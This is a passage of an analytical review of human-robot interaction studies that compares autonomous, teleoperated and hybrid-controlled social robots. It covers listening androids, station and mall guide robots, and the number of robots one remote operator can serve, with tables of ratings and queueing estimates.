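An earlier comparison using ERICA avoids several of these problems, although it didn't test a hybrid version. Inoue, Lala and colleagues (2020), in *An Attentive Listening System with Android ERICA*, had 20 people aged 70 to 90 talk to the android in person for seven minutes under autonomous control and seven under an operator's control. One conversation was about a memorable trip and the other about something delicious they had eaten recently. The researchers randomized the order of the two systems and the topics. They presented the results in July 2020 but don't say when they held the sessions.

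Because each person tried both systems, the comparison doesn't depend on two groups of people being alike. The operators were two amateur actresses, who spoke into a microphone and imitated ERICA's synthetic voice as well as they could. They were instructed to use only the kinds of reply that the software could produce, such as "mm-hm", a repeated word, a short question or "That is nice", but they decided which to use and when. The experiment therefore tests an operator's judgement and delivery within this limited range of replies.

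Participants rated statements about the robot from 1 to 7. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference.

| Statement about the robot or conversation | Autonomous | Operated | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| It listened with focus | 5.6 | 5.7 | .681 |
| It listened actively | 5.4 | 5.6 | .385 |
| It adequately encouraged my talk | 5.0 | 5.2 | .359 |
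| It was good at taking turns | 4.5 | 4.8 | .209 |
| It was easy to talk with | 4.9 | 5.4 | .116 |
| It listened seriously | 5.6 | 6.0 | .072 |
| It showed interest | 5.2 | 5.8 | .028 |
| It showed empathy towards me | 5.1 | 5.8 | .015 |
| I was satisfied with the dialogue | 4.6 | 5.3 | .012 |
| I want to talk with it again | 4.6 | 5.4 | .005 |
| It was kind | 4.7 | 5.6 | .004 |
| Its words were natural | 5.0 | 5.9 | .003 |
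| It understood the talk | 5.0 | 5.9 | .002 |

Inoue and colleagues conclude that the software matched the operators in basic skills, such as listening actively and encouraging people to talk, but not in understanding, interest and empathy. The evidence that it fell short is strong. Operators scored significantly higher on 11 of the questionnaire's 18 statements about the quality of the robot or the conversation, far more than chance would produce. The match in basic skills is less certain, because the operators also had a higher average on the other seven statements. With 20 people, a lack of significance can't show that the software was just as good.

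These results make those of Kawai and colleagues harder to explain. Kawai's empathy measure averages five statements, and ERICA's questionnaire has close equivalents for four of them. A full-time operator made no significant difference to ERICA's ratings on three of the four, which were about listening seriously, with focus and actively. Ratings differed clearly only on the fourth, about showing empathy. Yet in Kawai's later experiment, an operator who spoke for 4% of the time significantly raised the average of all five. The students may have been harder to please than the older people, or the on-screen character may have seemed less attentive than an android. The students may also have given the agent credit for listening because they knew a person was listening.

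The people who talked to ERICA don't seem to have noticed the operators. When asked whether a human was operating the robot, they gave an average of 3.3 out of 7 for the autonomous system and 2.9 for the one with an operator, which is not a significant difference. It is therefore unlikely that they rated the operated robot as more empathetic because they believed a human was there. This makes the ERICA experiment the better evidence that what an operator says can make a robot seem more empathetic.

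The replies suggest how the operators did it. The operators averaged 6.3 emotional remarks per session, such as "That is nice", compared with 2.3 for the software. They repeated the user's words about half as often as the software and used fewer stock phrases. Both made about 80 short listening sounds per session and averaged less than one follow-up question.

The software made few emotional remarks because it reacted only to words in a small dictionary of positive and negative terms. It still made mistakes. When one man said that a member of his family gets angry if he doesn't start eating while the food is hot, ERICA replied "That is bad", although he was only describing his family. Another person said that a trip remained in their heart, and ERICA replied "Heart". Two evaluators judged 58.2% of the software's replies appropriate, excluding listening sounds and plain stock phrases. The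 speech recogniser made about one error for every three words, which probably made the replies worse.

Part of the operators' advantage came from recognising good or sad news and making a simple remark about it. Better language software should be able to do this. Inoue and colleagues suggest using the operators' mix of replies to change the order in which the software chooses its own.

The evidence on engagement is more mixed. People said they were keener to talk to ERICA again when an operator controlled it, but they didn't talk more during the session. They spoke for 38.3 seconds of each minute with the autonomous system and 37.5 with the operators. They did use more different words with the operators, 32.6 per minute compared with 29.0, which could mean that they went into more detail or repeated themselves less.

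The larger collection of recordings that Elmers and colleagues analysed gave similar results. In attentive listening, users with an operator talked faster, laughed more, stumbled over their words less (in 6.7% of speech segments, compared with 8.1% without one) and made slightly more listening sounds of their own. But the statistical tests treat each segment as a separate observation, and each session contributed almost 200 on average. Segments from the same person tend to be alike, so the differences are less certain than the test results imply. The researchers also collected the recordings over several years, on subjects ranging from food to hardship during the COVID-19 pandemic, and users presumably laughed less when the subject was the pandemic.

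### A household robot under three kinds of control

In the listening experiments, an operator changes both what the robot does and, if users know about the operator, who they think they are talking to. Yamamoto, Yaguchi and colleagues (2020) come close to separating these effects in *Evaluation of Impression Difference of a Domestic Mobile Manipulator*, a study of a household robot that fetches objects. They measured affinity (friendly feelings towards the robot), not whether the robot seemed to understand or care. A journal published the results of their 2020 prototype evaluation online that June, and a preprint appeared in December 2025.

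Thirty-six people, 30 of them male engineering students, asked the robot for a pen through a text chat. It drove to a table, showed them the pens through its camera, picked up the one they chose and brought it to them. Each person did this under remote, autonomous and combined control, and knew which came next. The researchers balanced the order.

The robot did almost the same thing in all three conditions, and only the presentation changed. It always drove itself, and an operator always marked the chosen pen on the camera image to show which one to pick up. Under "remote control", the user chatted with the operator, who pretended to be driving. Under "autonomous control", the user chatted with the robot, and the operator marked the pen in secret. Under combined control, the only condition without any pretence, all three were in the chat, and the robot openly asked the operator for help with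 the pen.

| | Remote | Combined | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendliness, rated after each run (1 to 5) | 3.17 | 3.83 | 3.97 |
| Feeling relaxed, rated after each run (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.00 | 4.06 |
| Affinity, average rank at the end (1 is best) | 2.44 | 2.08 | 1.47 |
| Sense of security, average rank at the end (1 is best) | 1.75 | 1.83 | 2.47 |

Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that people felt most affinity for the autonomous robot, then the combined one, then the remote one. Ratings after each run and final rankings both gave this order, but not every difference was significant. In the ratings, the combined robot was significantly friendlier than the remote one but not significantly different from the autonomous one. In the rankings, the autonomous robot was significantly ahead of the combined one, but the combined one was not significantly ahead of the remote one. The safest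 conclusion is that people warmed more to a robot that seemed to act for itself than to one that seemed to be only an operator's tool.

The results for security conflict. In the final rankings, people felt significantly more secure when they knew a human was involved. Right after each run, however, they rated themselves slightly more relaxed with the autonomous robot than with the remote one. Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that some participants reconsidered the operator's contribution once they had tried all the conditions. Feeling relaxed for a few minutes may also be different from judging which robot is safest.

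The experiment favours the "autonomous" robot, because it had secret help. A robot that had to pick out the pen by itself would sometimes have brought the wrong one, and people might have liked it less. The "remote" robot also never wrote in the chat, so users had little reason to feel friendly towards it. The operator was also the system's developer. Still, the experiment suggests that an operator's visible presence doesn't automatically make people like a robot more. Where ratings improve with an operator, the improvement may depend on what the operator adds to the conversation.

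An operator can also be someone in the room. *近接操作型半自律ロボットを用いた家庭教育における親子間対話の促進* (呉, 窪田 and colleagues, 2026), a study of learning at home, compared parents and children who had no robot, an autonomous robot, or a robot that the parent partly controlled. Parents talked significantly more with the robot they controlled than with the autonomous one, and did not find it more work. The researchers had expected an autonomous robot to save parents effort but leave them less involved. Here the operator became more engaged, which is useful if the aim is to get parents and children talking but not if a service has to pay the operator.

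### What changes in a public place

Laboratory experiments are well suited to isolating the effect of an operator. Inoue and colleagues could have the same person talk to the same android twice, with the same kinds of reply available each time, and test whether an operator's choices made a difference. An experiment in a railway station could not be controlled this closely. But these controls also remove much of what an operator in a public place has to deal with.

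The most important difference is that participants couldn't show boredom by walking away, because every conversation with ERICA or with the listening system of Kawai and colleagues had a fixed length. The experiments therefore can't measure whether a takeover keeps someone talking who would otherwise have left, although that is the main reason for takeovers in attentive listening. Inoue and colleagues chose seven minutes because trials had shown that the software became too repetitive after that. The operators might have had a bigger advantage in a longer session and hardly any in a one-minute conversation.

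Participants also arrive ready to talk. The students had time to choose a subject and the older people were given one, whereas visitors to a public robot may have no subject in mind. An operator who is good at encouraging a holiday story may not be good at starting a conversation with a stranger, and none of these experiments tested that.

Background noise and groups affect the prompts as well. *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* describes ERICA listening to two visitors at an Expo for about a minute each before summing up the discussion. The software has to separate their voices to track what each has said. Four seconds of silence from one visitor may only mean that the other is talking, and a visitor may only have time for a short answer. Thresholds based on recordings of one person in a quiet room would probably produce many needless prompts.

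The software has also changed since the two listening experiments, whose autonomous systems had only keywords, dictionaries and set phrases. At the Expo, ERICA used a large language model to generate questions and another model to predict continuously when it should speak. The size of the operator's advantage in the experiments is therefore weak evidence of the advantage over a current system. Two of the four prompts would also need replacing, because a robot with a language model can ask a fluent question after every remark and still bore the person it is talking to.

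The hybrid operator in the experiment by Kawai and colleagues handled 20 eight-minute conversations, less than three hours in total, and listened to only one person at a time. An operator at a station may wait half an hour for a visitor and then have three arrive together. The laboratory results can't show how well that operator would judge when to speak, or how many visitors would still be there when the operator spoke.

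## Field trials with one robot: a train station and shopping malls

Shiomi and colleagues tested their guide robot at a train station for six days. It gave correct directions to 68.1% of visitors when it could call an operator, compared with 29.9% when it ran by itself. Most of the failures under hybrid control happened because visitors walked away before the operator said anything.

*A semi-autonomous communication robot*, the first paper on the trial, came out in March 2008, so the software is nearly twenty years old. The trial is still useful because the researchers also ran the robot without an operator and published enough counts for readers to check their conclusions.

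### What the software and the operator each did

Shiomi and colleagues based the robot's three-layer design on Donald Norman's model of human behaviour. The reactive layer handles safety and small lifelike movements. For example, it stops the robot if something touches the bumper and moves the robot's eyes when someone touches it. The behavioural layer contains short routines, such as greeting a visitor, playing with a child or giving directions to one of 38 places. It also contains 1,311 rules for choosing the next routine. The reflective layer consists of the operator, who deals with language, and the developers, who add new routines. The robot can run without the reflective layer, which made it easy to set up an autonomous version for comparison.

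Much of the robot's autonomy depended on equipment around it. Sensors covering an area of 4 by 8 metres located people with an average error of less than 21 cm, so the robot could approach them and point the right way from where they stood. It never hit anyone, even with more than 15 people around it. The software also turned up the robot's voice when the station got louder. A robot without this equipment would probably need its operator's help with more than language.

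The software called the operator in any of these situations:

- The robot had offered directions twice and detected no answer.
- The robot had run more than ten routines without giving directions.
- The robot had given directions three or more times in a row.
- The visitor had said something like "I don't understand".
- A motor was overloaded, or something had pressed a touch sensor for more than five seconds.

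The operator had a little over two hours of training and did not follow conversations until the software requested help. An operator who watched all the time might have stepped in before the software detected a problem, so the trial would have tested the operator's judgement instead of the request mechanism. After a request, the operator stayed in control until the visitor had finished.

The station was at the end of a line between the suburbs and the city centre. Most visitors were commuters and students, but families came at weekends to see the robot. The researchers divided the trial into time slots with and without the operator and balanced their order, so that neither version got all the busy periods.

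### More correct directions

The robot talked with 77 people under autonomous control and guided 23 of them correctly. Under hybrid control it talked with 91 and guided 62 correctly. The difference is 38 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24 to 52. The interval assumes that visitors are independent, which isn't true of members of the same family, but the difference is much too large to be due to chance.

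The researchers counted a visit as a success if the robot gave at least one correct set of directions, even if it got others wrong, so visitors who asked several times had several chances. The count also includes people who asked the way to something they could already see. The 68.1% success rate is a good measure of how often the robot could answer a question, but we can infer little from it about how many lost passengers found their way.

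Speech recognition was the main reason the autonomous robot failed. The recogniser got the meaning right for 334 of the 1,571 utterances it detected, or 21.3%. It had got over 90% of words right in a laboratory at 75 decibels, which is louder than the station's usual 65 to 70, so the average noise level wasn't the main problem.

The recogniser covered only about 100 words and a simple grammar, and just 51.3% of what visitors said fitted them. It could handle "Would you tell me the route to Kyoto?" but had difficulty with "Tell me how to go to Kyoto". If 51.3% of the detected utterances fitted, that is about 806, and the recogniser correctly recognised at most 41% even of those. Speech recognition has since improved, and a current robot would do much better by itself, so an operator would probably add less to the number of correct directions.

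Of the 91 visitors who used the robot under hybrid control, 29 got no correct directions, mostly because they left before the operator took over. Others got wrong directions because the speech recogniser mistook one request for another and the robot did not call the operator. It usually did call when the recogniser detected nothing or rejected what it had heard, because the software could detect that an answer was missing. Better speech recognition makes undetected mistakes rarer, but any robot that calls for help only when its own software detects a problem can still make them.

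Visitors also rated the robot from 1 to 7. They gave significantly higher ratings under hybrid control for how well they understood its explanations, how well it understood them, and how natural its behaviour was. Safety ratings did not differ significantly, which is unsurprising because the same software controlled the robot's safety stops in both conditions. The autonomous robot's ratings were all around the middle of the scale.

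The station robot's naturalness ratings improved, but Kawai and colleagues, whose users could hear the voice change at each takeover, found no significant improvement. The station robot kept its synthetic voice throughout. The researchers hadn't told visitors about the operator, so knowing that a human was listening is unlikely to explain the higher ratings. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the voice, because a robot that answers the question will seem more natural than one that doesn't, whatever its voice.

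The researchers collected 77 questionnaires in the autonomous condition and 91 in the hybrid one, the same as the numbers of visitors. It is very unlikely that everyone at a busy station filled one in, especially as the researchers asked children to do so only if they understood its purpose. The researchers may have counted only people who returned a questionnaire. If so, the success rates and the ratings both leave out anyone who gave up and left to catch a train, and both success rates are probably too high.

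### How well the software called for help

To test the request mechanism, Shiomi and colleagues defined the robot as needing help when a visitor either looked at it in silence for 10 seconds after it had spoken or asked for directions twice. These situations occurred 85 times under hybrid control. The software called the operator within 10 seconds in 32 cases, within 20 seconds in 61, and before the end of the interaction in 72, but never called in the other 13.

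The researchers emphasise the 72 calls, 84.7% of the total, but the 32 prompt calls may matter more to a visitor. A call also doesn't bring an immediate answer, because an operator who hasn't been listening has to work out what is going on. Some visitors complained in written comments about long waits.

The definition of needing help also favours the mechanism, because it is based on silence and repeated requests, which are close to what the mechanism's rules detect. A visitor who asked once, got the wrong directions and left would not count. The 84.7% is therefore the share of fairly visible problems that led to a call, and the share of all problems must be lower if the robot misheard many requests.

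The software called for help 95 times, and 72 of those calls (76%) were needed, compared with only about one in five for the hypothetical 70%-accurate detector. The 23 needless calls came from 490 situations where the robot needed no help, a rate of 4.7%. But those situations include times when nobody had been on the floor sensors for more than three seconds. There were only 91 visitors, so if each visit counts at most once, about 400 of the 490 must have been times when the floor was empty. Needless calls are easy to avoid at such times, so the trial provides much less evidence about how often the software would interrupt a conversation that was going well.

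More recent software can still miss problems that a person in the room would notice at once. *RoboCafé in the Open* (Pineda, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026) describes an autonomous coffee robot that used language models to talk with customers in a university building. On two days, one customer turned off its speaker soon after ordering, but the software kept generating replies and recording them as spoken. An operator who waited for a call, as at the station, might not have found out either.

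Calling the operator sooner would have helped visitors who were about to leave. The software could, for example, have called after one missed answer instead of two. The operator would have received more needless calls, but these matter little when an operator has only one robot and is free most of the time. Waiting longer to call makes sense only as preparation for having one operator look after many robots.

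### How much of the operator's time it took

Shiomi and colleagues report that the operator controlled the robot for 11,527 of the experiment's 45,900 seconds (12 hours and 45 minutes), or 25% of the time. But the robot was idle for 25,822 seconds. People were interacting with it for the remaining 20,078 seconds, and the operator controlled it for 57% of that time, while the software handled the other 43%.

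The 25% describes how busy the operator was at this station, and the 57% describes how much help a visit needed. The two are linked:

*operator load, idle time included* = *share of time with visitors* × *operator's share of visit time*

At the station, this load is 0.44 × 0.57, or 25%. If the robot were somewhere busier, with visitors 80% of the time, the load would rise to 46% with no change in the software.

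It is unclear which condition the totals cover. The article refers to the hybrid condition when it gives the 25%, but it describes the 45,900 seconds only as "the experimental time". If the total also includes the autonomous slots, in which the operator never took control, the operator's true load under hybrid control was higher than both percentages.

A rough check suggests that the totals cover only the hybrid condition. If the 20,078 seconds covered all 168 visitors, and visits lasted equally long in both conditions, the 91 visitors under hybrid control would account for about 10,900 seconds, which is less than the time the operator spent in control. The totals could still cover both conditions if hybrid visits were longer, perhaps because an operator kept them going. In either case, the operator controlled the robot for at least 57% of the time that visitors spent with it under hybrid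 control.

If the totals cover only the hybrid condition, the average visit lasted about three minutes and 40 seconds, and the operator was in control for a little over two minutes. That is long for giving directions to a bus stop, partly because each takeover lasted until the end of the visit. Returning control to the software after each answer would have reduced the operator's workload, but the software might have failed on the next question. Visitors also stayed to play with the robot and ask for more directions, so the operator spent some of the time entertaining people who already had the help they came for.

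At the autonomous success rate, the robot would have guided about 27 of the 91 visitors correctly, so the operator's help meant that about 35 more were guided correctly. Each extra success took about five and a half minutes of operator control and about 22 minutes of the operator's total time. Staff at an information desk could surely help a visitor in less time. The economic case for such a robot depends on one operator serving several robots, or on the robot doing something useful besides giving directions.

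The station operator was free between calls, an advantage over the experiment by Kawai and colleagues, in which the operator had to follow every conversation. The station operator's time in control includes the time spent listening, so the operator could in principle have spent the rest of the day helping other robots.

### Guide and coupon robots in shopping malls

*A Communication Robot in a Shopping Mall* (Kanda, Shiomi and colleagues, 2010) describes a longer trial with a similar division of labour. The robot gave directions, chatted about shops and tried to build rapport with customers, whom it identified by radio tags. An operator controlled it part of the time, because speech recognition was difficult and to supply knowledge the software lacked. The robot had 2,642 interactions in 25 days, about 106 a day.

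Operators did less as the trial went on, and Kanda and colleagues used what the operators had supplied to make the robot more autonomous. This is encouraging, but the main results include no comparison with a robot that had no operator. Operator time could also have fallen for other reasons, such as customers learning what the robot could answer. The favourable questionnaire results come from 235 people who had signed up for a tag so that the robot could recognise them, and such people probably like robots more than the average shopper does.

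*Recommendation effects of a social robot for advertisement-use context* (Shiomi, Shinozawa and colleagues, 2013) describes another study at a shopping mall, in which the operator had a different job. The robots offered visitors directions and discount coupons. The operator listened to what visitors said and pressed the matching button, and the software chose the robot's response. The operator also started each interaction when a visitor greeted the robot or stood within three metres of it for more than three seconds.

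The researchers call this robot semi-autonomous, but they also describe the operator as simulating part of the system, as in a Wizard of Oz study. The operator did the speech recognition throughout, so the software never had to request help. Because the operator had to hear every answer and watch for every new visitor, they couldn't leave the robot alone even when it was working well.

In the first trial, visitors used a mouse and a large display to choose coupons. The researchers tried the display by itself, with a robot 30 cm tall, and with one 120 cm tall.

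| | Display only | With small robot | With larger robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who passed by | 5,698 | 6,325 | 4,300 |
| People who used the system | 7 | 95 | 154 |
| Users who approached the robot first | – | 70 | 91 |
| Users who printed a coupon | not given | 14 | 8 |

Each robot attracted far more users than the display did. The larger one attracted the most, but its users were less likely to print a coupon. Shiomi, Shinozawa and colleagues conclude that the small robot is better for advertising. But the two robots were almost equal in coupons printed per thousand passers-by, at about 2.2 for the small robot and 1.8 for the larger one. Each set-up ran for only four hours on a single weekday, so the robots' results can't be separated from differences between the days.

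In the second trial, the small robot printed the coupons itself, and the researchers compared three ways of offering them. When visitors chose from the full list, 16 of 138 printed a coupon. When the robot recommended a particular shop, 10 of 118 did. When it showed the list and then offered a recommendation, 19 of 104 did. A recommendation alone was the best way to promote a particular shop, with ten coupons printed for the recommended shops, compared with one under each of the other two approaches.

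Neither trial tested an autonomous robot, so the results show what a robot and its script can do when a person reliably understands the customers, but not how many coupons the robot would have given out without an operator. In the second trial, the robot gave out 45 coupons in 12 hours, or one for every 16 minutes of an operator's time. Nearly three-quarters of the 360 users only talked to the robot or asked for directions.

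### Real visitors and the pull of novelty

Blair and colleagues point out that most "real-world" studies of social robots still take place in controlled settings with participants chosen in advance. People in public places behave in ways that such studies rule out. *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (2026) notes that many encounters are very brief and happen only once, because people share a space with the robot without intending to use it. In the coupon trial, even the larger robot failed to attract about 97% of passersby.

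If the operator takes over slowly, a visitor in a public place may leave, whereas a laboratory participant might only rate the robot a point or two lower on a questionnaire.

Yet people may stay because they are curious about the robot, not because they need its service. At the station, curiosity about what the robot could do led to more users and more repeated questions than an ordinary service would have had. It probably also made some visitors patient enough to talk for more than 20 seconds to a robot that didn't react. A commuter who had seen the robot every day for a year would presumably leave sooner, so more of the operator's takeovers would come too late.

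The comparison between the two conditions is more reliable than the individual percentages, because curious people used the robot in both. Novelty can explain why 91 people talked to the hybrid robot, but not why it guided twice as large a share of its users as the robot in the other condition. The size of this advantage could still change once the novelty wears off.

*Social Robots in the Wild and the Novelty Effect* (2024) describes a robot that recommended wine in a small supermarket. The robot attracted people who had no intention of buying wine, and high ratings from them are poor evidence that the service is good. Their behaviour also suggested a very different opinion of the robot from the one in the completed surveys.

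遠藤, 小川 and colleagues (2023) describe another station trial in *自律対話ロボットの福知山駅での運用事例*. They put a small autonomous robot in Fukuchiyama station in Japan to reduce the workload of station staff. It talked with more than 190 customers but did not always provide the service the researchers had planned. They suggest that the kinds of people who talked to it, its position in the station and the sample conversations displayed beside it all contributed. An operator could do little about the robot's position or the sample conversations.

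Novelty can wear off quickly. The coffee robot answered a median of six utterances on a customer's first visit, but only 0.5 on return visits. It answered no utterances in half of the return visits, compared with about 16% of first visits. Pineda and colleagues also found that the robot answered a median of eight utterances when customers came with companions, compared with two when they came alone. A robot tested with groups may therefore look more engaging than it would be for a lone traveller.

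The drop on return visits may have causes other than boredom. Three customers made 22 of the 40 return visits, so a few quiet regulars could account for much of the drop. The researchers also switched between a chatty version of the robot and one that spoke mainly about the order and ignored remarks not meant for it. They used the less talkative version for the whole third week, and return visits tend to come later in a trial, so the robot's behaviour may have caused part of the decline.

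A robot can also become more persuasive as people get to know it. Song, Baba and colleagues (2024), in *New Comer in the Bakery Store*, put a small robot in a Japanese bakery two days a week for six months. A voice actress always spoke for it, so this was teleoperation, not hybrid control. Among weekly customers, 8% of those meeting the robot for the first time said they had bought something it recommended, compared with 33% of those who had met it two or three times and 48% of those who had met it more often. Among less frequent customers, the share stayed at around 25% however often they had met the robot.

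Song and colleagues surveyed each customer only once, so these figures compare different people. Customers who disliked the robot may have stopped coming on the days it was there, or refused to answer the questions. Some customers would have bought the recommended bread anyway. Still, novelty alone doesn't easily explain the results, since its effect should have been greatest at the first meeting. Regular customers may have more use for a robot that tells them about today's bread than for one that shows them the way to a bus stop they already know.

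## One operator for several robots

Better software saves money only if the operator can spend the freed time on something else, most obviously another robot. If it had cut the station operator's load from 25% to 10%, the operator would still have had to be there all day. *Symbiotic Society with Avatars (SSA)*, by Seo, Young and colleagues, describes the larger goal of letting one person be in several places at once by controlling several robots.

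An operator's fan-out is the number of robots that one person can run at once. If each robot needs the operator for a share *s* of the time (the operator load), one operator can serve at most 1/*s* robots. At the station's level of traffic, the load is 25%, so the limit is four robots. If visitors were there all the time, the load would be 57%, and one operator couldn't fully serve two robots.

In practice, an operator cannot reach the limit because calls overlap. Suppose four station robots each needed help a quarter of the time, independently. For 32% of the time no robot would need help, and for 26% of the time at least two would need it at once. Real calls would probably overlap more, because a train brings many visitors at once.

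*Teams*, an online reference page on human-robot interaction, notes that few scientific studies directly address how many remote robots one person can manage (fan-out). *How Many Robots Is Too Many?* (Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski, 2024) reviewed research on people who control several mobile robots and also found little information.

### Why a conversation is hard to share

A search robot that stops at an obstacle can usually wait a minute for instructions, but it is harder to keep a visitor waiting after they have asked a question. Glas, Kanda and colleagues (2009) faced both kinds of demand in *Field trial for simultaneous teleoperation of mobile social robots*, because their operator helped four robots drive around a shopping arcade and talk. They built a single priority model that combines conversations, which need the operator in real time, with navigation tasks, which the operator can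 schedule.

The operator's hearing is another limit. People can follow one voice in a crowded room, but this skill doesn't let them follow several conversations at once. Kawai and colleagues designed their parallel job interviews on the assumption that nobody can understand several conversations at the same time, and that reading several live transcripts is hardly easier. The aquarium system of Sakai and colleagues shows the operator video from two booths but plays the sound from only one. The operator switches the sound by clicking on the other video.

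An operator with several robots will nearly always join a conversation partway through. Monitoring several robots also makes the operator less able to notice problems the software misses, such as a visitor who is about to leave with the wrong directions.

### Spacing out the calls

*Simultaneous teleoperation of multiple social robots* (Glas, Kanda and colleagues, 2008) describes the earliest of these systems and appeared in the same year as the first paper on the station robot. One operator ran up to four robots, all of them talking with people, by controlling one at a time and monitoring the others in the background. The researchers also found a way to measure how difficult the operator's task was, and showed that reducing how often two robots needed the operator at once improved the robots' performance.

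In *Teleoperation of Multiple Social Robots*, Glas, Kanda and colleagues (2012) present "proactive timing control", a technique that automatically staggers when the robots need the operator. This works because a robot's need for help is often predictable. A guide robot is most likely to need an operator just after it asks where a visitor wants to go, since the answer could be anything. If the operator is busy, the robot can talk about the shops for a little longer before it asks.

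Sharing one operator among several robots works best when the robots lead the conversation. Kawahara and colleagues classify presentations and job interviews as tasks in which the system takes the initiative, whereas the user takes it in attentive listening. A listening robot can't postpone the moment when a user runs out of things to say.

Glas and colleagues tested the four-robot system in simulations and in a laboratory experiment based on real-world interactions, and they report that it was effective. Passers-by may be less patient than the laboratory participants.

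The number of robots one operator can run depends on how long visitors are willing to wait, so a count of robots means little without a measure of service. Zheng, Glas and colleagues (2011), in *How many social robots can one operator control?*, propose customer satisfaction as that measure. They studied what operators do while controlling a robot, built a model of the team, and used it to simulate performance and calculate fan-out, the number of robots one operator can control. They then put robots in a shopping mall to show that a business could check the level of service before installing anything.

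*Designing and Implementing a Human–Robot Team for Social Interactions* (Zheng, Glas and colleagues, 2013), a later and more detailed version of this work, added techniques for managing the flow of conversation and for deciding which robot the operator should help next. A designer can compare these techniques with the paper's simulation tool. The simulation takes few resources to run, but its results depend on how patient the simulated customers are. If the designer bases their patience on people meeting a robot for the first time, the tool will probably overestimate how many robots one operator can handle.

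Mobile robots can also gain time by travelling more slowly. In *Supervisory control of multiple social robots for navigation*, Zheng, Glas and colleagues (2013) studied how slowly a robot can travel before the person with it finds the speed unacceptable. People tolerated slower speeds if the robot talked to entertain them on the way. The researchers used these results in an algorithm that adjusts each robot's behaviour as it travels, so that one operator can supervise several robots. They tested the algorithm in a shopping mall.

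### Two booths at an aquarium

Sakai and colleagues ran the best-documented trial of a shared operator at Nifrel, an aquarium and museum in Osaka, for 13 days in November 2021. One operator looked after two booths near the exit, each with two small robots on a desk. They hired two women for the job, neither of whom had worked at the aquarium, and trained them to use the system and recommend souvenirs.

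Each pair of robots had a proxy robot, which the operator could speak through, and an assistant robot, which always had a synthetic voice. A visitor pressed a button to begin. The assistant robot asked what the visitor had seen or liked, and the proxy robot asked for details. After each round of questions, the software chose three of 19 items from the museum shop and showed them on the operator's screen. The operator picked one and pressed a button to request a takeover.

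The robots then talked to each other before the operator spoke. For example, the assistant robot might say it was glad that the visitor liked white tigers, and ask the proxy robot to suggest something for someone who likes them. The operator thus learned what the visitor liked and had a question to answer, which made it easy to think of a first sentence.

The operator could also make the assistant robot speak during the recommendation. If the operator pressed the price button, the assistant robot asked "How much is it?" and the operator answered. In an hour of video from a busy period, the operator used such buttons 2.1 times per conversation, and each exchange took about ten seconds. Sakai and colleagues estimate that these exchanges filled half of the operator's part of the conversation.

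The recap also took time. On average, the operator's conversation with a visitor lasted 45.3 seconds, but 81.3 seconds passed between the request for a takeover and the press of the stop button. The other 36 seconds presumably went mainly on waiting for the robots to finish speaking and on listening to the recap. Although paired robots make it easier for an operator to join a conversation, they don't necessarily increase the number of conversations the operator can join.

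### What the visitors thought

The trial had 708 participants. Sakai and colleagues excluded people who quit partway through, didn't answer the questionnaire, or answered it more than once for the same conversation. That left 391, of whom 178 had an operator and 213 got a recommendation from the robots alone.

Visitors who had an operator reported a significantly stronger desire to buy the recommended item. The researchers found no significant effect on satisfaction, how well the robots seemed to understand, how natural the presentation was, or how intrusive it felt. They suggest that visitors enjoyed talking to a robot and having a souvenir photograph so much that the recommendation hardly affected their satisfaction. The ratings for understanding may have been similar because the questions about visitors' preferences came from the same software in both conditions.

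The researchers also asked visitors how likely they were to recommend the robots to a friend, from 0 to 10. The net promoter score, a standard business measure, is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 0 to 6. The score was higher with an operator, and the distribution of answers differed significantly (*p* = .012). The difference came from fewer answers of 0 to 6 and more of 7 or 8, so the operator seems to have mainly prevented poor impressions rather than created enthusiastic ones. Ratings in the listening experiment by Kawai and colleagues had a similar pattern, with fewer low scores for the hybrid version.

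The researchers also don't report sales, and people who want to buy something may not buy it. In the coupon trial, most people who enjoyed the robot never printed a coupon.

### Whether the comparison is fair

The comparison may overstate the benefit of having an operator, because the researchers switched a conversation to the autonomous condition if the operator had difficulty managing it. Some of these visitors may have come when the operator was busy, and moving them would bias the comparison little. Others may have been hard to talk to, and moving them would lower the autonomous ratings and raise the hybrid ones.

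A fairer method would compare all visitors on days with an operator, including those the operator didn't speak to, with all visitors on days without one. This is also the comparison that matters to a business. On days with an operator, the operator took part in 286 of the 366 completed conversations, or 78%. If the other visitors gained nothing, the average benefit per visitor was about 78% of the benefit to those who spoke with the operator.

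Visitors also got a recommendation sooner with an operator, after 104.0 seconds rather than 202.8, because the operator could step in before the robots had asked all their questions. The autonomous robots always asked every one. Some of the stronger desire to buy could therefore come from a quicker conversation. Sakai and colleagues controlled for this time in their analysis, which makes that explanation less likely, but time and condition were so closely correlated that the analysis can't fully separate their effects.

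The researchers also assigned whole days to one condition or the other. There were only 13 days, so a school trip or a rainy weekend could affect the result more than you would expect with a sample of 391 people.

None of this affects the figures on how well the operator handled two booths. When both were occupied, the operator completed the earlier recommendation 194 times, and in 148 of those cases (76.3%) then managed to start one at the other booth. Causes of failure included unstable network connections and the operator being unable to start again quickly enough. The shortest gap between one takeover and the request for the next was nine seconds, which Sakai and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of grasping a conversation's history in so little time.

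### How long visitors would wait

In the busiest hour, the two booths had 17 conversations. If the operator took over once in each, for 81.3 seconds, the takeovers would fill 23 minutes, or 38% of the operator's time. It seems the operator could easily handle twice as many conversations if more booths were added.

A simple queue with one server gives a less comfortable answer. It assumes that calls come at random at a steady average rate, that takeovers vary widely in length (many short ones and a few long ones), that the operator answers calls in order, and that nobody gives up. If *u* is the share of time the operator is busy, then:

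*average wait* = *average length of a takeover* × *u*/(1 − *u*)

With two booths, the average wait is about 51 seconds. With four, the operator is busy 77% of the time and the average wait is about four and a half minutes, longer than the robots' questions took even without an operator. Doubling the number of booths makes the wait more than five times as long because a busier operator has less free time to clear a backlog.

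The simple queue exaggerates the problem, however, because it assumes that calls keep arriving at the same rate however many visitors are waiting. A booth whose visitor is waiting can't make another call, so with four booths nobody is ever behind more than three others. The last column of the table allows for this. It assumes that each booth goes an average of 342 seconds between the end of one takeover and the next call, which is what 17 conversations an hour implies if the waits in the trial were negligible.

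| Booths | Operator's busy time, simple queue | Average wait, simple queue | Average wait, limited number of booths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 51 s | 16 s |
| 3 | 58% | 1 min 50 s | 36 s |
| 4 | 77% | 4 min 29 s | 1 min 2 s |
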